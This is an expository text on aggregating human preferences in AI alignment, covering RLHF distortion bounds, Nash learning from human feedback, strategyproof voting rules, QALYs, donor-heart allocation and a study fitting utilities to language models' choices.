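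In their model, each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every output and chooses x over y with probability s(β(u(x) − u(y))). The number β is the same for everyone, and a higher β means fewer inconsistent choices. When the developer draws the two outputs in each comparison independently, the fitted reward ranks outputs by their Borda score, the average share of comparisons that an output wins. (The name comes from the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed a related voting rule.)

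To see why, fix a prompt. Let μ(y) be how often the developer draws output y, and let p(x ≻ y) be the share of people's choices that x wins against y. An output counts as winning half its comparisons with itself. At the best fit, a small change in r(x) can't make the data more probable. Setting the derivative to zero gives

Σᵧ μ(y)·p(x ≻ y) = Σᵧ μ(y)·s(r(x) − r(y)).

The left side is the Borda score of x, so the fitted model reproduces each output's overall win rate. The right side depends on x only through r(x) and increases with it, so an output with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward. Gölz and colleagues credit this observation to Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell.

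A high win rate doesn't imply a high average utility. Suppose an assistant can answer questions about a station either briefly or with step-free directions, and β is 5.

| | Share of users | Brief answer | Step-free directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair users | 19% | 0 | 1 |
| Everyone else | 81% | 0.1 | 0 |
| Average utility | | 0.081 | **0.19** |
| Win rate | | **50.5%** | 49.5% |

Wheelchair users pick the directions 99% of the time, and everyone else picks the brief answer 62% of the time. The brief answer narrowly wins overall, so it gets the higher reward, although the directions have more than twice its average utility. Wheelchair users have ten times as much at stake as the others, but a choice frequency can't go above 100%, so their preference moves it only 49 points from an even split, while the others' much weaker preference moves it 12.

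Using one β for everybody also makes an interpersonal comparison of utility, because it implies that people who choose with equal consistency have the same amount at stake. If Ana answers carefully and Ben answers while watching television, the model treats her preferences as stronger than his. This gives people a reason to exaggerate their consistency, and Wojtowicz and colleagues cite a proof that labellers in RLHF can steer the learned policy by changing how often they choose each option.

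### How much average utility can be lost

Gölz and colleagues measure the loss by distortion, the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a method achieves, in the worst case over all populations:

distortion = max over populations of [average utility of the best policy / average utility of the method's policy].

In the station example, the ratio is 0.19/0.081, or about 2.3. When each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

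(β/2)·(1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

however many people take part. This is about 2.5 when β is 5. As a guide to realistic values, Gölz and colleagues suppose that someone picks the worst possible output over the best 1% of the time. Then β is ln 99, or about 4.6, and the bound is 2.34.

The bound is the ratio of two slopes, each measuring how much the choice frequency shifts per unit of utility difference. For a tiny difference, the slope is β/4, which is 1.25 when β is 5. For the largest possible difference, from 0 to 1, it is s(β) − ½, or 0.493. Weak preferences therefore count up to 1.25/0.493 ≈ 2.53 times as much per unit as strong ones.

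To prove that no method can do better, Gölz and colleagues construct a population much like the one in the station example. They make the majority's preference very weak, set the size of the minority so that every pair of outputs splits exactly 50–50, and add many more outputs that the majority likes just as much as the brief answer. The comparisons are then like fair coin tosses, so no method can use them to identify the output the minority needs. Any choice is a guess, and with enough outputs it will almost always be wrong. The output the minority needs has an average utility approaching 2.53 times that of the others.

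If each person makes two or more comparisons, a method might detect the minority from patterns within one person's answers. The bound still applies to any method, including RLHF, that rarely picks an output that loses to every other one. The loss comes from combining different people's answers. If one person compared the same pairs repeatedly, the Bradley–Terry model would recover their utilities exactly and the distortion would be 1.

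Distortion also depends on the zero point of the utility scale, which people's choices don't determine. Adding 1 to everyone's utility for both answers about the station changes nobody's choices, but it lowers the ratio from 2.3 to 1.19/1.081, or 1.1. A distortion of 2.5 is therefore alarming only if zero stands for something definite, such as getting no useful answer.

A single lottery question per person could avoid the problem. Gölz and colleagues point out that average utility would be easy to estimate if people gave some answer with a probability that rose linearly with their utility. Comparisons don't have this property, but standard gambles with random odds do. Suppose the assistant draws a number q between 0 and 1 at random and asks a user to choose between the brief answer for certain and a lottery that gives an outcome worth 1 with probability q and an outcome worth 0 otherwise.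 Someone with utility u picks the brief answer whenever q is below u, which happens with probability u. On average, 8.1% of people then pick the brief answer, which is exactly its average utility, and 19% pick the step-free directions when offered the same kind of choice. The developer would still have to find two anchor outcomes that matter equally to everyone, and errors would distort the results near the ends of the scale. But the bound comes from the form of the question, so asking more people to compare outputs doesn't remove it.

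### Nash learning from human feedback

In 2024 Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which has no reward model. It treats training as a game in which two policies each produce an output, and the payoff is how much more often people prefer one policy's output to the other's. The developer uses the equilibrium policy, which no other allowed policy can beat on average. If there is no limit on how far the policy can move from the original model, the method is the same as a voting rule called maximal lotteries.

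NLHF has exactly the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee from one comparison per person, and the proof takes only a few lines. Write A(x) for the average utility of x. The two slopes above imply that, for any two outputs,

p(x ≻ y) − ½ ≤ (β/4)·A(x) − (s(β) − ½)·A(y).

The same inequality holds for policies, because we can average it over their outputs. Let x be NLHF's policy and y the policy with the highest average utility. Since x wins at least half the time against any other policy, the left side is at least 0. With β = 5, this gives 0 ≤ 1.25·A(x) − 0.493·A(y), so y's average utility is at most 2.53 times that of x.

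This guarantee holds regardless of which pairs people compared and how close the new policy must stay to the original model. But NLHF doesn't make better use of every dataset. With only two possible answers about the station, it also chooses the brief one, because that answer wins 50.5% of the time. Gölz and colleagues analyse one prompt at a time, so their result doesn't help a developer weigh a typo on one prompt against a drug dose on another.

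### When RLHF does much worse

Without a limit on how far the policy can move, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of the lower bound, or about 6.4 when β is 5. Gölz and colleagues prove that with a limit, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. Their construction uses three outputs, and we can adapt it to a travel assistant with β at 5.

| | Share of users | Short summary | Notes on train models | Full itinerary |
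|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail enthusiasts | 3% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Everyone else | 97% | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Average utility | | 0.194 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| Win rate against the full itinerary | | 3.2% | 3.6% | |

Suppose people compared outputs from a better model that produced the full itinerary 200 times as often as either the summary or the notes. The rewards for the summary and the notes would then depend almost entirely on comparisons with the itinerary. Both would nearly always lose, but the notes would lose slightly less often because the enthusiasts love them, so the notes would get the higher reward. The summary wins 71% of direct comparisons with the notes, but these would be too rare to affect the fit.

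The original model almost never writes full itineraries, and the limit on how far the policy can move prevents it from starting to write them. But the policy can shift between the summary and the notes. RLHF picks the notes, so average utility is 0.03 when it could have been about 0.19, a ratio of 6.5. NLHF would use the direct comparison and pick the summary.

The loss can be worse if the developer doesn't draw the two outputs in a pair independently. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion then has no upper limit, whatever β is. They raise the same concern about Chatbot Arena, which ranks chatbots with a Bradley–Terry model and deliberately shows new and highly ranked ones more often.

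Nika Haghtalab, one of the three researchers, then co-wrote a partial defence of RLHF. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), argue that the exponential loss comes from the mismatch between the outputs that people compared and the outputs that the original model writes. Two changes to the assumptions lead to a much better result for RLHF:

- The developer draws the outputs for comparison from the reference policy, so that there is no mismatch.
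- The developer clips the fitted rewards, cutting off extreme values before training the policy on them.

RLHF's distortion then grows only in proportion to β, as NLHF's does. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) specify in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that this holds when β is at least 1, in the limit of infinitely many comparisons. Oko and colleagues find that if there is a mismatch, the distortion is of order β·B, up to logarithmic factors, in a representative range of penalty strengths. B is an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between how often an output appears in the comparisons and how often the original model writes it. A thousandfold mismatch corresponds to a B of about 7, so the distortion grows far more slowly than the mismatch.

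If people had compared outputs that the travel assistant's original model actually writes, nearly every comparison between different outputs would have been the summary against the notes. The summary would have won most of them, and RLHF would have selected it.

A developer who collects comparisons of its own model's outputs is therefore fairly safe from the exponential loss, at least at first, but one who reuses comparisons of other models' outputs, as Whitfill and Slocum did to train Mistral-7B, may not be. The improved guarantee is also less precise than NLHF's because it leaves out a constant factor, so it doesn't imply a distortion near 2.5 when β is 5. The plain-language summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* says that without a mismatch RLHF can be "nearly as useful on average as the best possible model". This claim is stronger than the theorem, since even a method with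 the lowest possible distortion can fall well short of the best model.

### Different answers for different groups

The lower bound applies when everyone gets the same policy. An assistant that knows which users need step-free directions can give them those directions and give everyone else a brief answer. Average utility is then 0.19 + 0.081 = 0.271, compared with 0.19 for the best single answer, so the distortion relative to that answer is 0.7.

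Learning a separate policy for each group is easy if the groups don't overlap. But a user may be a wheelchair user, over 65 and a daily commuter, and can receive only one answer. With 20 overlapping groups there are up to about a million combinations, too many to learn separately. Brodkey and colleagues propose a method called groupwise learning from human feedback (GLHF) that avoids this:

1. Each group keeps its own lottery over outputs, and a weight.
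2. A user receives a weighted mixture of the lotteries of all the groups they belong to.
3. The user makes one comparison. Every group they belong to then shifts its lottery towards the output that won, and groups whose lotteries would have done better than the mixture gain weight.
4. The final policy averages the policies from all the rounds.

Given enough comparisons, every group's distortion is provably at most the same (β/2)(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)), measured against the best single lottery for that group. The number of comparisons required grows with the logarithm of the number of groups and is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group. If a group's members share a favourite output that the policy is free to choose, the group's distortion approaches 1. The lower bound still applies if the groups are unrelated to what people want, as when an assistant knows only its users'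 ages and can't tell from them who needs step-free directions.

Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, treating the ratings as utilities. They simulated one error-free comparison per person for training and evaluated the result on other people's ratings. The six groups were everyone, plus groups defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. On average, the worst-served group had a distortion of 1.08 with GLHF and 1.28 with NLHF. With errors in the simulated comparisons (β = 4), the figures were 1.09 and 1.27.

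These experiments are exploratory. Brodkey and colleagues picked the coffee groups by judgment after seeing some of the data, and a rating isn't a vNM utility, so averaging ratings assumes that one point means the same to everybody. The gain also looks smaller compared with a policy that ignores preferences. Serving a coffee at random gave a worst-group distortion of 1.12, only slightly worse than GLHF. It did better than NLHF because NLHF raised the average by favouring coffees that some groups disliked.

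Random choice did much worse when the options included bad ones. In a second study, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 played 16 personas and rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?", two of which were factually wrong. The worst-group distortion was 1.07 for GLHF, 1.36 for NLHF and 1.74 for a random answer. A developer who wants to serve minorities well therefore can't rely on spreading the outputs evenly. A trial using real users' choices between chatbot answers would test GLHF better than either of these studies.

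## When people answer strategically

So far, Ana and Ben have answered every question honestly. But when an assistant adds up their utilities, either one can sometimes get a better result by lying. Suppose they are choosing among three outings, and each person's scale runs from 0 to 1.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Ben | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Total from honest answers | 1.2 | **1.7** | 0 |
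| Total if Ana reports 0 for Y | **1.2** | 1.0 | 0 |

Ana's lie gets her X instead of Y, which raises her utility by 0.3 and lowers Ben's by 0.8. The equal-range rule doesn't prevent this, because her false report still runs from 0 to 1. The same lie works under equal variance and Nash's product.

Ben can respond by reporting 0 for X. X and Y then tie at 1, and a coin toss between them gives Ana 0.85 and Ben 0.6. Their true total is 1.45, compared with 1.7 if both had been honest.

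Ana needs to know something about Ben to lie safely. If his utilities for X, Y and Z were really 0, 0.8 and 1, reporting 0 for Y would produce a tie between X and Z. A coin toss between those is worth only 0.5 to her, while an honest report would have got her Y, worth 0.7. The lie also hurts her if the assistant uses the same utilities when she travels alone, because it would then give up a guaranteed Y for a 1% chance of X. Designers can therefore discourage lying by measuring utilities before anyone knows the options and using them for private decisions as well as shared ones.

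### Rules that leave no reason to lie

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved that if three or more options can win, the only strategyproof rules that don't use chance are those that always follow the same person's preferences.

Rules that use chance do a little better. *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) covers rules that turn people's rankings into a lottery. Every strategyproof rule of this kind is a random draw among simpler rules. In each simpler rule, either only one person's answers matter or only two fixed options can win. If the rule must also never pick an option when everyone prefers another, it has to be a random dictatorship, which draws a person with fixed chances and picks that person's favourite. *Straightforwardness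 of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (Gibbard, 1978) extends the analysis to procedures in which people can choose from any finite list of responses.

According to Brandl (2015), in *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences*, Aanund Hylland showed in 1980 that the only reasonable strategyproof rules are still random dictatorships, even when people report utilities instead of rankings. These rules include some way of choosing when a person has several favourites, but they use none of the cardinal information that the lottery questions collected. For Ana and Ben, the result is a coin toss between X and Y, which is also what they get if both exaggerate.

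Random dictatorship does worst when there is a good compromise. Suppose Ana's utilities for options X, Y and Z are 1, 0.9 and 0, and Ben's are 0, 0.9 and 1. Picking one of them at random to decide gives each an expected utility of 0.5, though both would prefer Y. Using the random draw when everyone prefers Y violates unanimity about lotteries, which is one of Harsanyi's conditions. So with three or more options and no limit on what people's utilities can be, no rule can satisfy Harsanyi's conditions and be strategyproof unless it always follows the same person.

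A strategyproof rule can use the strength of people's preferences if designers accept some inefficiency. For example, the assistant could pick Ana or Ben at random and let that person choose between Y for certain and a coin toss between X and Z. Ana has no reason to lie, because if she is picked, she gets whichever option she chooses. But even if both liked X best, they would get it at most half the time.

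Designers might also want to use chance less often. Barbera (1977), in *The Manipulation of Social Choice Mechanisms that Do Not Leave "Too Much" to Chance*, showed that a rule that respects unanimity and leaves little to chance is either manipulable or dictatorial. Lederer (2025), in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, studies what is possible when people can have only certain utility functions. One of his rules picks an option with certainty if all but k people rank it first, and otherwise uses a random dictatorship. It is strategyproof for people whose utility gap between their first and second choices is at least k times the gap between their second and last.

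Ana doesn't meet this condition. Suppose ten people vote, k is 1, eight people like Y best, one likes Z best, and Ana likes X best. If she votes honestly, the random draw gives her an expected utility of 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.66. If she votes for Y, it gets nine votes and wins for certain, which gives her 0.7. If her utility for Y were 0.5 or less, she would gain nothing by lying. Lederer also proves that if people may be almost indifferent between their top two options, no strategyproof and efficient rule can be much more decisive than a random dictatorship.

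It can also help if only certain combinations of preferences can occur. *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains* (Brandt, 2023) considers an odd number of voters whose preferences always produce an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. Picking that option is then strategyproof, but designers rarely know in advance that such an option will exist.

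### Why not charge people for their influence?

Economists often solve this problem with payments. Under the standard scheme, each person pays for the loss that their answers cause everyone else. If Ana's lie changes the outing from Y to X, Ben loses 0.8, so she would pay 0.8 to gain 0.3. If both are honest, Ana pays nothing and Ben pays 0.3, because she would have had X without him. That leaves him with 0.7, which is more than the 0.2 he would get from X.

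To collect these payments, the designers have to use money as the common unit, which favours richer people. It is also hard to imagine a hospital charging patients for influence over how an AI allocates organs. Developers normally pay the people who compare a chatbot's outputs rather than charging them. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) think payments are often impractical and look for a method that doesn't need them. Payments make more sense in online advertising, where companies already pay for influence.

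### Voting on each decision separately

Wojtowicz and colleagues obtain more strategyproof rules by making a stronger assumption about utilities. They consider a system that repeatedly chooses between two options, such as two patients who need a kidney, and assume that each person's utility for an option is a weighted sum of its features. The features can include squares and products of the original measurements, so utility can be nonlinear in those measurements.

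They summarise what the system does in an impact vector, which has one number per feature:

impact = average of (difference in features) × (chance of picking the first option − ½).

Suppose the features are years of life gained and years spent waiting, and the system faces two decisions equally often.

| | Extra years gained by the first patient | Extra years the first patient has waited | Chance of picking the first patient | Contribution to the impact |
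|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision 1 | 4 | −2 | 75% | (1, −0.5) |
| Decision 2 | 2 | −6 | 25% | (−0.5, 1.5) |

The average is (0.25, 0.5). Compared with tossing a coin, the system picks patients who on average gain 0.25 more years of life and have waited half a year longer. If Ana gives a year of life a weight of 1 and a year of waiting 0.5, the system is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5 to her. If Ben's weights are 0.2 and 1, it is worth 0.55 to him. The system affects everyone's utility only through the two averages, so maximising total utility is a linear optimisation problem that standard software can solve.

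Because Ana's utility adds up across decisions, she wants her preferred side to win each one and never needs to give up one decision to get another. Designers can therefore record only which side each person favours and hold a separate vote on each decision. This method is strategyproof as long as an extra vote for a side never lowers its chance of winning, a condition that both majority vote and random dictatorship meet. Gibbard's and Hylland's theorems don't rule this out, because they cover a much wider range of possible preferences.

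A developer can run a random dictatorship without drawing a person each time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model with the right amount of randomness in its choices gives each person the same expected utility as drawing a person would, either exactly or as closely as the developer likes.

They also find that ordinary RLHF is close to such a rule. If the training comparisons resemble the decisions the system will face, the fitted model has the same effect as drawing a labeller at random for each decision and copying their choice. RLHF is then strategyproof if each labeller always makes the same choice when given the same comparison. If their choices vary, labellers can gain by exaggerating how consistent they are.

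Separate votes ignore how much people care. Suppose nine people would each gain 1 from an option and one person would lose 10. The option would lower total utility by 1, but a random dictatorship would pick it 90% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss from random dictatorship can be arbitrarily large, then measure it on four sets of real choices. The table gives the loss as a share of the largest gain in total utility a system could achieve over a coin toss.

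| | Utility lost under random dictatorship | Average gap between majority and minority | Accuracy of the linear model on new choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 66 points | 87.8% |
| Language-model responses | 26.0% | 60 points | 74.5% |
| Charitable food distribution | 31.0% | 52 points | 79.5% |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 41 points | 60.1% |

A gap of 66 points means that people split 83% to 17% on a typical decision. A random dictatorship loses more when people disagree more, because the random draw follows the minority more often. If people split 80–20 and all care equally, it loses 40% of the possible gain, whereas a majority vote loses nothing. A designer might still prefer the random draw, because it gives minorities some influence over every decision.

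The trolley figure is probably the least reliable. The linear model predicted those choices only slightly better than chance, and errors in the fitted weights make people appear to disagree more than they do.

### Limits on harm to a person or group

In the language-model data, some people were worse off than with coin tosses under random dictatorship, ordinary RLHF and even the system that maximised total utility. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to prevent this by maximising the total subject to a minimum for each person:

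(person's weights) · impact ≥ minimum.

A minimum of 0 means that nobody does worse than with coin tosses. The designers can instead let each person lose up to, say, 5% of the most they could have gained, or set the minimum for a group's average. They can also allow larger personal losses when the benefit to everyone else is large. Each version has the same solution as maximising a weighted sum that gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below the minimum. On the language-model data, raising the minimum lowered average utility, and a few people accounted for most of the decrease.

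The paper doesn't show that these rules are strategyproof, and people seem to have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose each person's total must be at least 0, and Ana loses 0.4 on one kind of decision and gains 0.5 on another. Her total is 0.1, so she gets no extra protection. If she reports the loss as 0.8, her total appears to be −0.3, and the system has to decide some cases of the first kind her way. Designers who want both harm limits and honest answers may need independent evidence of harm, such as medical records.

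### Taking the median in RLHF

Kleine Buening and colleagues study labellers who care about the final policy and can misreport their preferences when answering comparisons. Each labeller's utility is a weighted sum of features, as in the kidney example.

One of their examples can be illustrated with a travel guide. Ana cares only about train times, and Ben only about scenery. Answer A scores 0.5 on both features, while answer B scores 0.75 on train times and 0 on scenery. If both compare the answers honestly, A wins with a total score of 1 to B's 0.75. If Ana instead answers as if she disliked scenery as much as she likes train times, her false weight on scenery cancels Ben's, so B wins by 0.75 to 0.5 and she gains 0.25. She loses nothing by lying because she doesn't care about scenery. Labellers can similarly manipulate a method that maximises the utility of the worst-off labeller. In another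 example, a single labeller lowers average utility almost to zero by pretending to care about a feature that matters to nobody.

They also prove that with k labellers, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible average utility. To see why, suppose each of ten labellers has a different favourite, worth 1 to them and 0 to the others, and that a compromise output is worth 0.99 to everyone. A random dictatorship always picks somebody's favourite, so the average utility is 0.1 instead of the 0.99 the compromise would give. Rules that choose between two outputs fixed in advance don't help, because with enough outputs the compromise is unlikely to be one of the two.

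Their own method avoids this limit by making an extra assumption, that the developer can raise or lower each feature independently of the others. It has three steps:

1. Fit each labeller's weights separately, with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, take the median of the labellers' weights.
3. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable medians within the margins of error.

The median makes exaggeration much less effective. Suppose five labellers give a feature weights of −0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6. If the first reports −5 instead of −0.2, the average falls from 0.24 to −0.72, but the median stays at 0.3. If the developer knew everyone's reported weights exactly, honesty would always be best. Because the developer has to estimate them from comparisons, a labeller can still gain a little by lying, but at most an amount proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of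 features and n is the number of comparisons per labeller. With four times as many comparisons, the limit is half as large.

The assumption about features is demanding, since an answer can't be both very short and very detailed. Kleine Buening and colleagues also claim that the policy approaches the best one as the numbers of labellers and comparisons grow. Their proof assumes the median weight approaches the average, which isn't true when preferences are lopsided. Suppose 19% of users give step-free directions a weight of 1 and everyone else gives them −0.1. The average is 0.109, so including the directions raises total utility, but the median is −0.1, so the method leaves them out no matter how many labellers there are.

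### Whether people actually do this

There is little direct evidence that real annotators misreport their preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that labellers might do so to promote their political views, but they present this as a possibility, not something they observed. Wojtowicz and colleagues treat the choices in their four datasets as honest.

Most paid labellers seem unlikely to lie strategically. A contractor who is one of thousands has little influence on the result and may never use the product, so carelessness is probably a bigger problem. Developers should worry more about participants with a lot to gain, such as a company whose products the assistant might recommend. Fake product reviews show that some businesses will manipulate ratings when it is profitable.

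An experiment could test this by asking two randomly assigned groups the same questions and telling only one that its answers will shape a system its members will use. If people gave a low score to a popular second choice, as Ana did with Y, and then chose it over a gamble when the decision affected only themselves, that would suggest they had lied. More consistent answers in the group that was told would be weaker evidence, since its members might just be taking more care.

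## Three cases in which elicited utilities set the objective

For decades, health agencies have used people's answers about gambles and trade-offs to decide what to fund. Two recent projects similarly use elicited utilities to set objectives, one for an algorithm that allocates donor hearts and the other for a language model.

### Quality-adjusted life years

A quality-adjusted life year (QALY) is a year of life multiplied by a number for the person's health, where full health is 1 and being dead is 0. Health economists can measure the number with a standard gamble between full health and immediate death. They more often use a time trade-off, which asks how many years in full health would be as good as, say, ten years in a given state. If someone answers seven, the state's value is 0.7.

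The standard gamble and the time trade-off give the same value for someone who satisfies the vNM axioms and is risk-neutral about healthy years, so that ten years for certain are as good as a coin flip between five and fifteen. They give different values for someone more cautious, such as Ana, whose utility for t years in a state is V·√t, where V is 1 for full health. The standard gamble gives V. In the time trade-off, she picks the number of years in full health, x, that is as good as ten years in the state, so √x = V·√10 and x/10 = V². A state worth 0.8 on the gamble is worth 0.64 on the time trade-off. Probability weighting and loss aversion also tend to raise the value that the gamble gives.

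England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) uses QALYs when it advises the National Health Service on treatments. Under its methods manual, patients describe their health on a standard questionnaire, and members of the public value those health states. The British values that NICE has used for many years come from time trade-off interviews with about 3,000 people. NICE applies the average value to everyone in the same health state and adds up QALYs across patients. This makes an interpersonal comparison, because a year in full health counts the same for everyone.

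NICE has usually accepted treatments that cost up to £20,000–£30,000 per QALY, and in December 2025 the UK government announced a rise to £25,000–£35,000. Suppose a treatment costs £80,000 and restores someone to full health for ten years. The table uses the two values that Lipman and colleagues found for their mildest state of ill health.

| | Value of the state | QALYs gained | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|
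| Standard gamble | 0.75 | 10 × 0.25 = 2.5 | £32,000 |
| Time trade-off | 0.67 | 10 × 0.33 = 3.3 | £24,000 |

The first cost is near the top of the new range and the second is below it, so the form of the question could decide whether patients get the treatment. (NICE also discounts future years, which would lower both gains.)

Many disabled people object that QALYs give their lives a lower value. If a year of life using a wheelchair counts as 0.7 QALYs, a drug that adds ten years of life gains 7 QALYs for a wheelchair user and 10 for someone in full health. In 2019 the US National Council on Disability called for a ban on QALYs. In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services barred the health programmes it funds from using measures that give extra years of life a lower value because of disability to deny or limit care.

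One reply is to ask disabled people for the values, since they often rate their own health higher than the public does. If they gave 0.95, the drug would gain 9.5 QALYs. But a treatment that restored walking would then gain only 0.05 QALYs a year instead of 0.3, so paying for it would be harder to justify. Another reply is to count every added year equally, whatever the person's health. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an American organisation that assesses drug prices, reports such a measure alongside QALYs. This measure treats the two groups alike, but it also gives ten extra years in severe pain the same value as ten extra years in good health.

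Defenders of NICE can add that it evaluates treatments and doesn't rank individual patients. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because a life-extending drug for wheelchair users would still have to be 30% cheaper to look equally cost-effective. The objection seems right that a value of 0.7 measures how much of their own life people would give up to avoid needing a wheelchair, not how much saving a wheelchair user matters compared with saving someone else.

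In a sum of QALYs, as in any sum of utilities, many small gains can also outweigh one large one. When Oregon ranked treatments by cost and benefit in 1990, its first draft put capping teeth above surgery for ectopic pregnancy, a condition that can be fatal.

NICE responds to part of this problem by giving extra weight to severe conditions. It multiplies QALYs by 1.2 if patients stand to lose at least 12 QALYs, or at least 85% of the QALYs they could otherwise expect, and by 1.7 if they stand to lose at least 18, or at least 95%. At the higher weight, a treatment that costs £50,000 per QALY counts as costing about £29,000. NICE chose these weights largely so that the new rule would cost about as much as an earlier one for end-of-life treatments, and didn't derive them from the gambles and time trade-offs.

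### Allocating donor hearts

Zilberstein and colleagues asked people to compare whole systems for allocating hearts. In one question, the first system gained 9.7 years of life per donor heart, and 53.5% of patients who didn't get a transplant survived a year on the waiting list. The second system gained 10.4 years per heart and had a waiting-list survival rate of 67.4%, but its transplant rate for patients from disadvantaged communities was 57.2% instead of 62.6%. Participants saw six such figures for each system and could also answer that the two systems were too close to call.

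Twenty-six people from academic communities finished the survey, 14 of them with doctorates. They each answered between 17 and 74 questions, averaging 40. Another 22 people quit after an average of about eight questions. A group like this can show that the method works, but it doesn't represent patients or the public.

The researchers fitted a weighted sum of the six figures to each person's answers, then tested it on ten new questions. It predicted 76% of the answers, or 80% when they left out the pairs that people found too close to call. Accuracy on the remaining pairs rises to 94% if near-ties, where the sum favours the wrong system by no more than 0.1, also count as correct.

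They also tested three language models on the 13 participants who had explained some of their choices. The weighted sum correctly predicted 82.3% of the 130 test answers. The best language model reached 79.2%, only four answers fewer, when it was also given the weighted sum's prediction. Without that prediction, the three models scored 65–73%. The comparison doesn't show that people's utilities are linear, because a language model could fail for other reasons. Fitting a curved formula to the same answers would test that more directly.

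To combine people's preferences, the researchers treated each person's six weights as a vector, scaled it to length 1 and averaged the vectors. This gives more influence to people who care about many things than making each person's weights add up to 1 would. Suppose one person cares only about years of life and another cares equally about all six figures. In the average, years of life gets about 3.5 times the weight of any other figure if the vectors have length 1, and seven times if each person's weights add up to 1.

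The researchers then trained an allocation policy on data from January to March 2019 to maximise the combined utility, and tested it in a simulation of the rest of that year. The table compares it with current US policy, a "greedy" policy that always picks the patient with the most predicted years of life to gain, and the best allocation possible with perfect foresight. The first column gives the average weights, scaled to add up to 1.

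| | Average weight | Current policy | Greedy policy | Trained policy | Perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per heart | 0.37 | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| One-year survival without a transplant | 0.28 | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Transplant within a year | 0.12 | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Transplant rate, biologically hard-to-match patients | 0.10 | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
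| Transplant rate, disadvantaged communities | 0.09 | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Miles travelled per heart | 0.04 | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Combined utility | | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
| Share of the perfect-foresight utility | | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1 |

The scores in the last row depend on the arbitrary zero point. Adding 0.5 to every combined utility would raise current policy's score from 0.66 to 0.84. A safer measure is the share of the gap between current policy and perfect foresight that each policy closes. The trained policy closes 84% of the gap, and the greedy policy closes 77% without using anyone's answers.

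Most of the improvement comes from giving hearts to the patients with the most years to gain. The participants' other priorities add another seven percentage points, mainly by raising the transplant rate for disadvantaged communities from 60.8% to 66.2%. The trained policy also beats current policy on everything except distance, so almost any reasonable weights would favour it. All these results rely on statistical predictions of years gained. If the predictions are too optimistic for some patients, a policy that favours patients with high predictions will look better in the simulation than it would be in practice.

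None of the questions involved lotteries, so the survey didn't measure attitudes to risk. Suppose a new policy would either raise the transplant rate for disadvantaged patients to 70% or lower it to 50%, with equal probability, while the existing policy keeps it at 60%. The weighted sum treats the two policies as equally good. But a participant who strongly preferred the certain 60% could have given the same survey answers as one who was indifferent. With thousands of patients, bad luck in individual cases largely averages out, but a mistake in the predictions could affect everyone at once. Lottery questions could show whether participants want to protect against such a mistake, and give the researchers utilities to which Harsanyi's theorem applies.

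### Utilities of language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering*, a paper from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, fitted utilities to the choices of language models themselves. They gave 23 models pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, which ranged from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty, and required each model to answer "A" or "B". They asked about each pair 20 times, ten in each order. They then gave every outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and chose the values that best fitted

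chance of choosing x over y = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve is below z. This is close to the Bradley–Terry model, except that some outcomes can produce more erratic choices than others. For GPT-4o, the fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of choices on new pairs, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random. Larger models were generally more consistent.

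As in RLHF, the scale of these utilities comes from how inconsistently a model chooses between sure outcomes, so they may not predict its choices under risk. The researchers tested this with lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. They estimated each lottery's utility from the model's choices, treating the lottery as one more outcome, and compared it with the probability-weighted average of its prizes' utilities. The average error was smaller in models with higher scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (the correlation was −0.87). The same trend appeared for lotteries with no stated probabilities, such as the result of an election. These are trends across models, so the error in any one model could still be too large for its utilities to be reliable.

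Some of the fitted preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The researchers acknowledge that such results are hard to interpret because the outcomes were descriptions of the world with no shared starting point. For example, a model that assumes cancer has already been cured may assign little utility to the statement that it has been.

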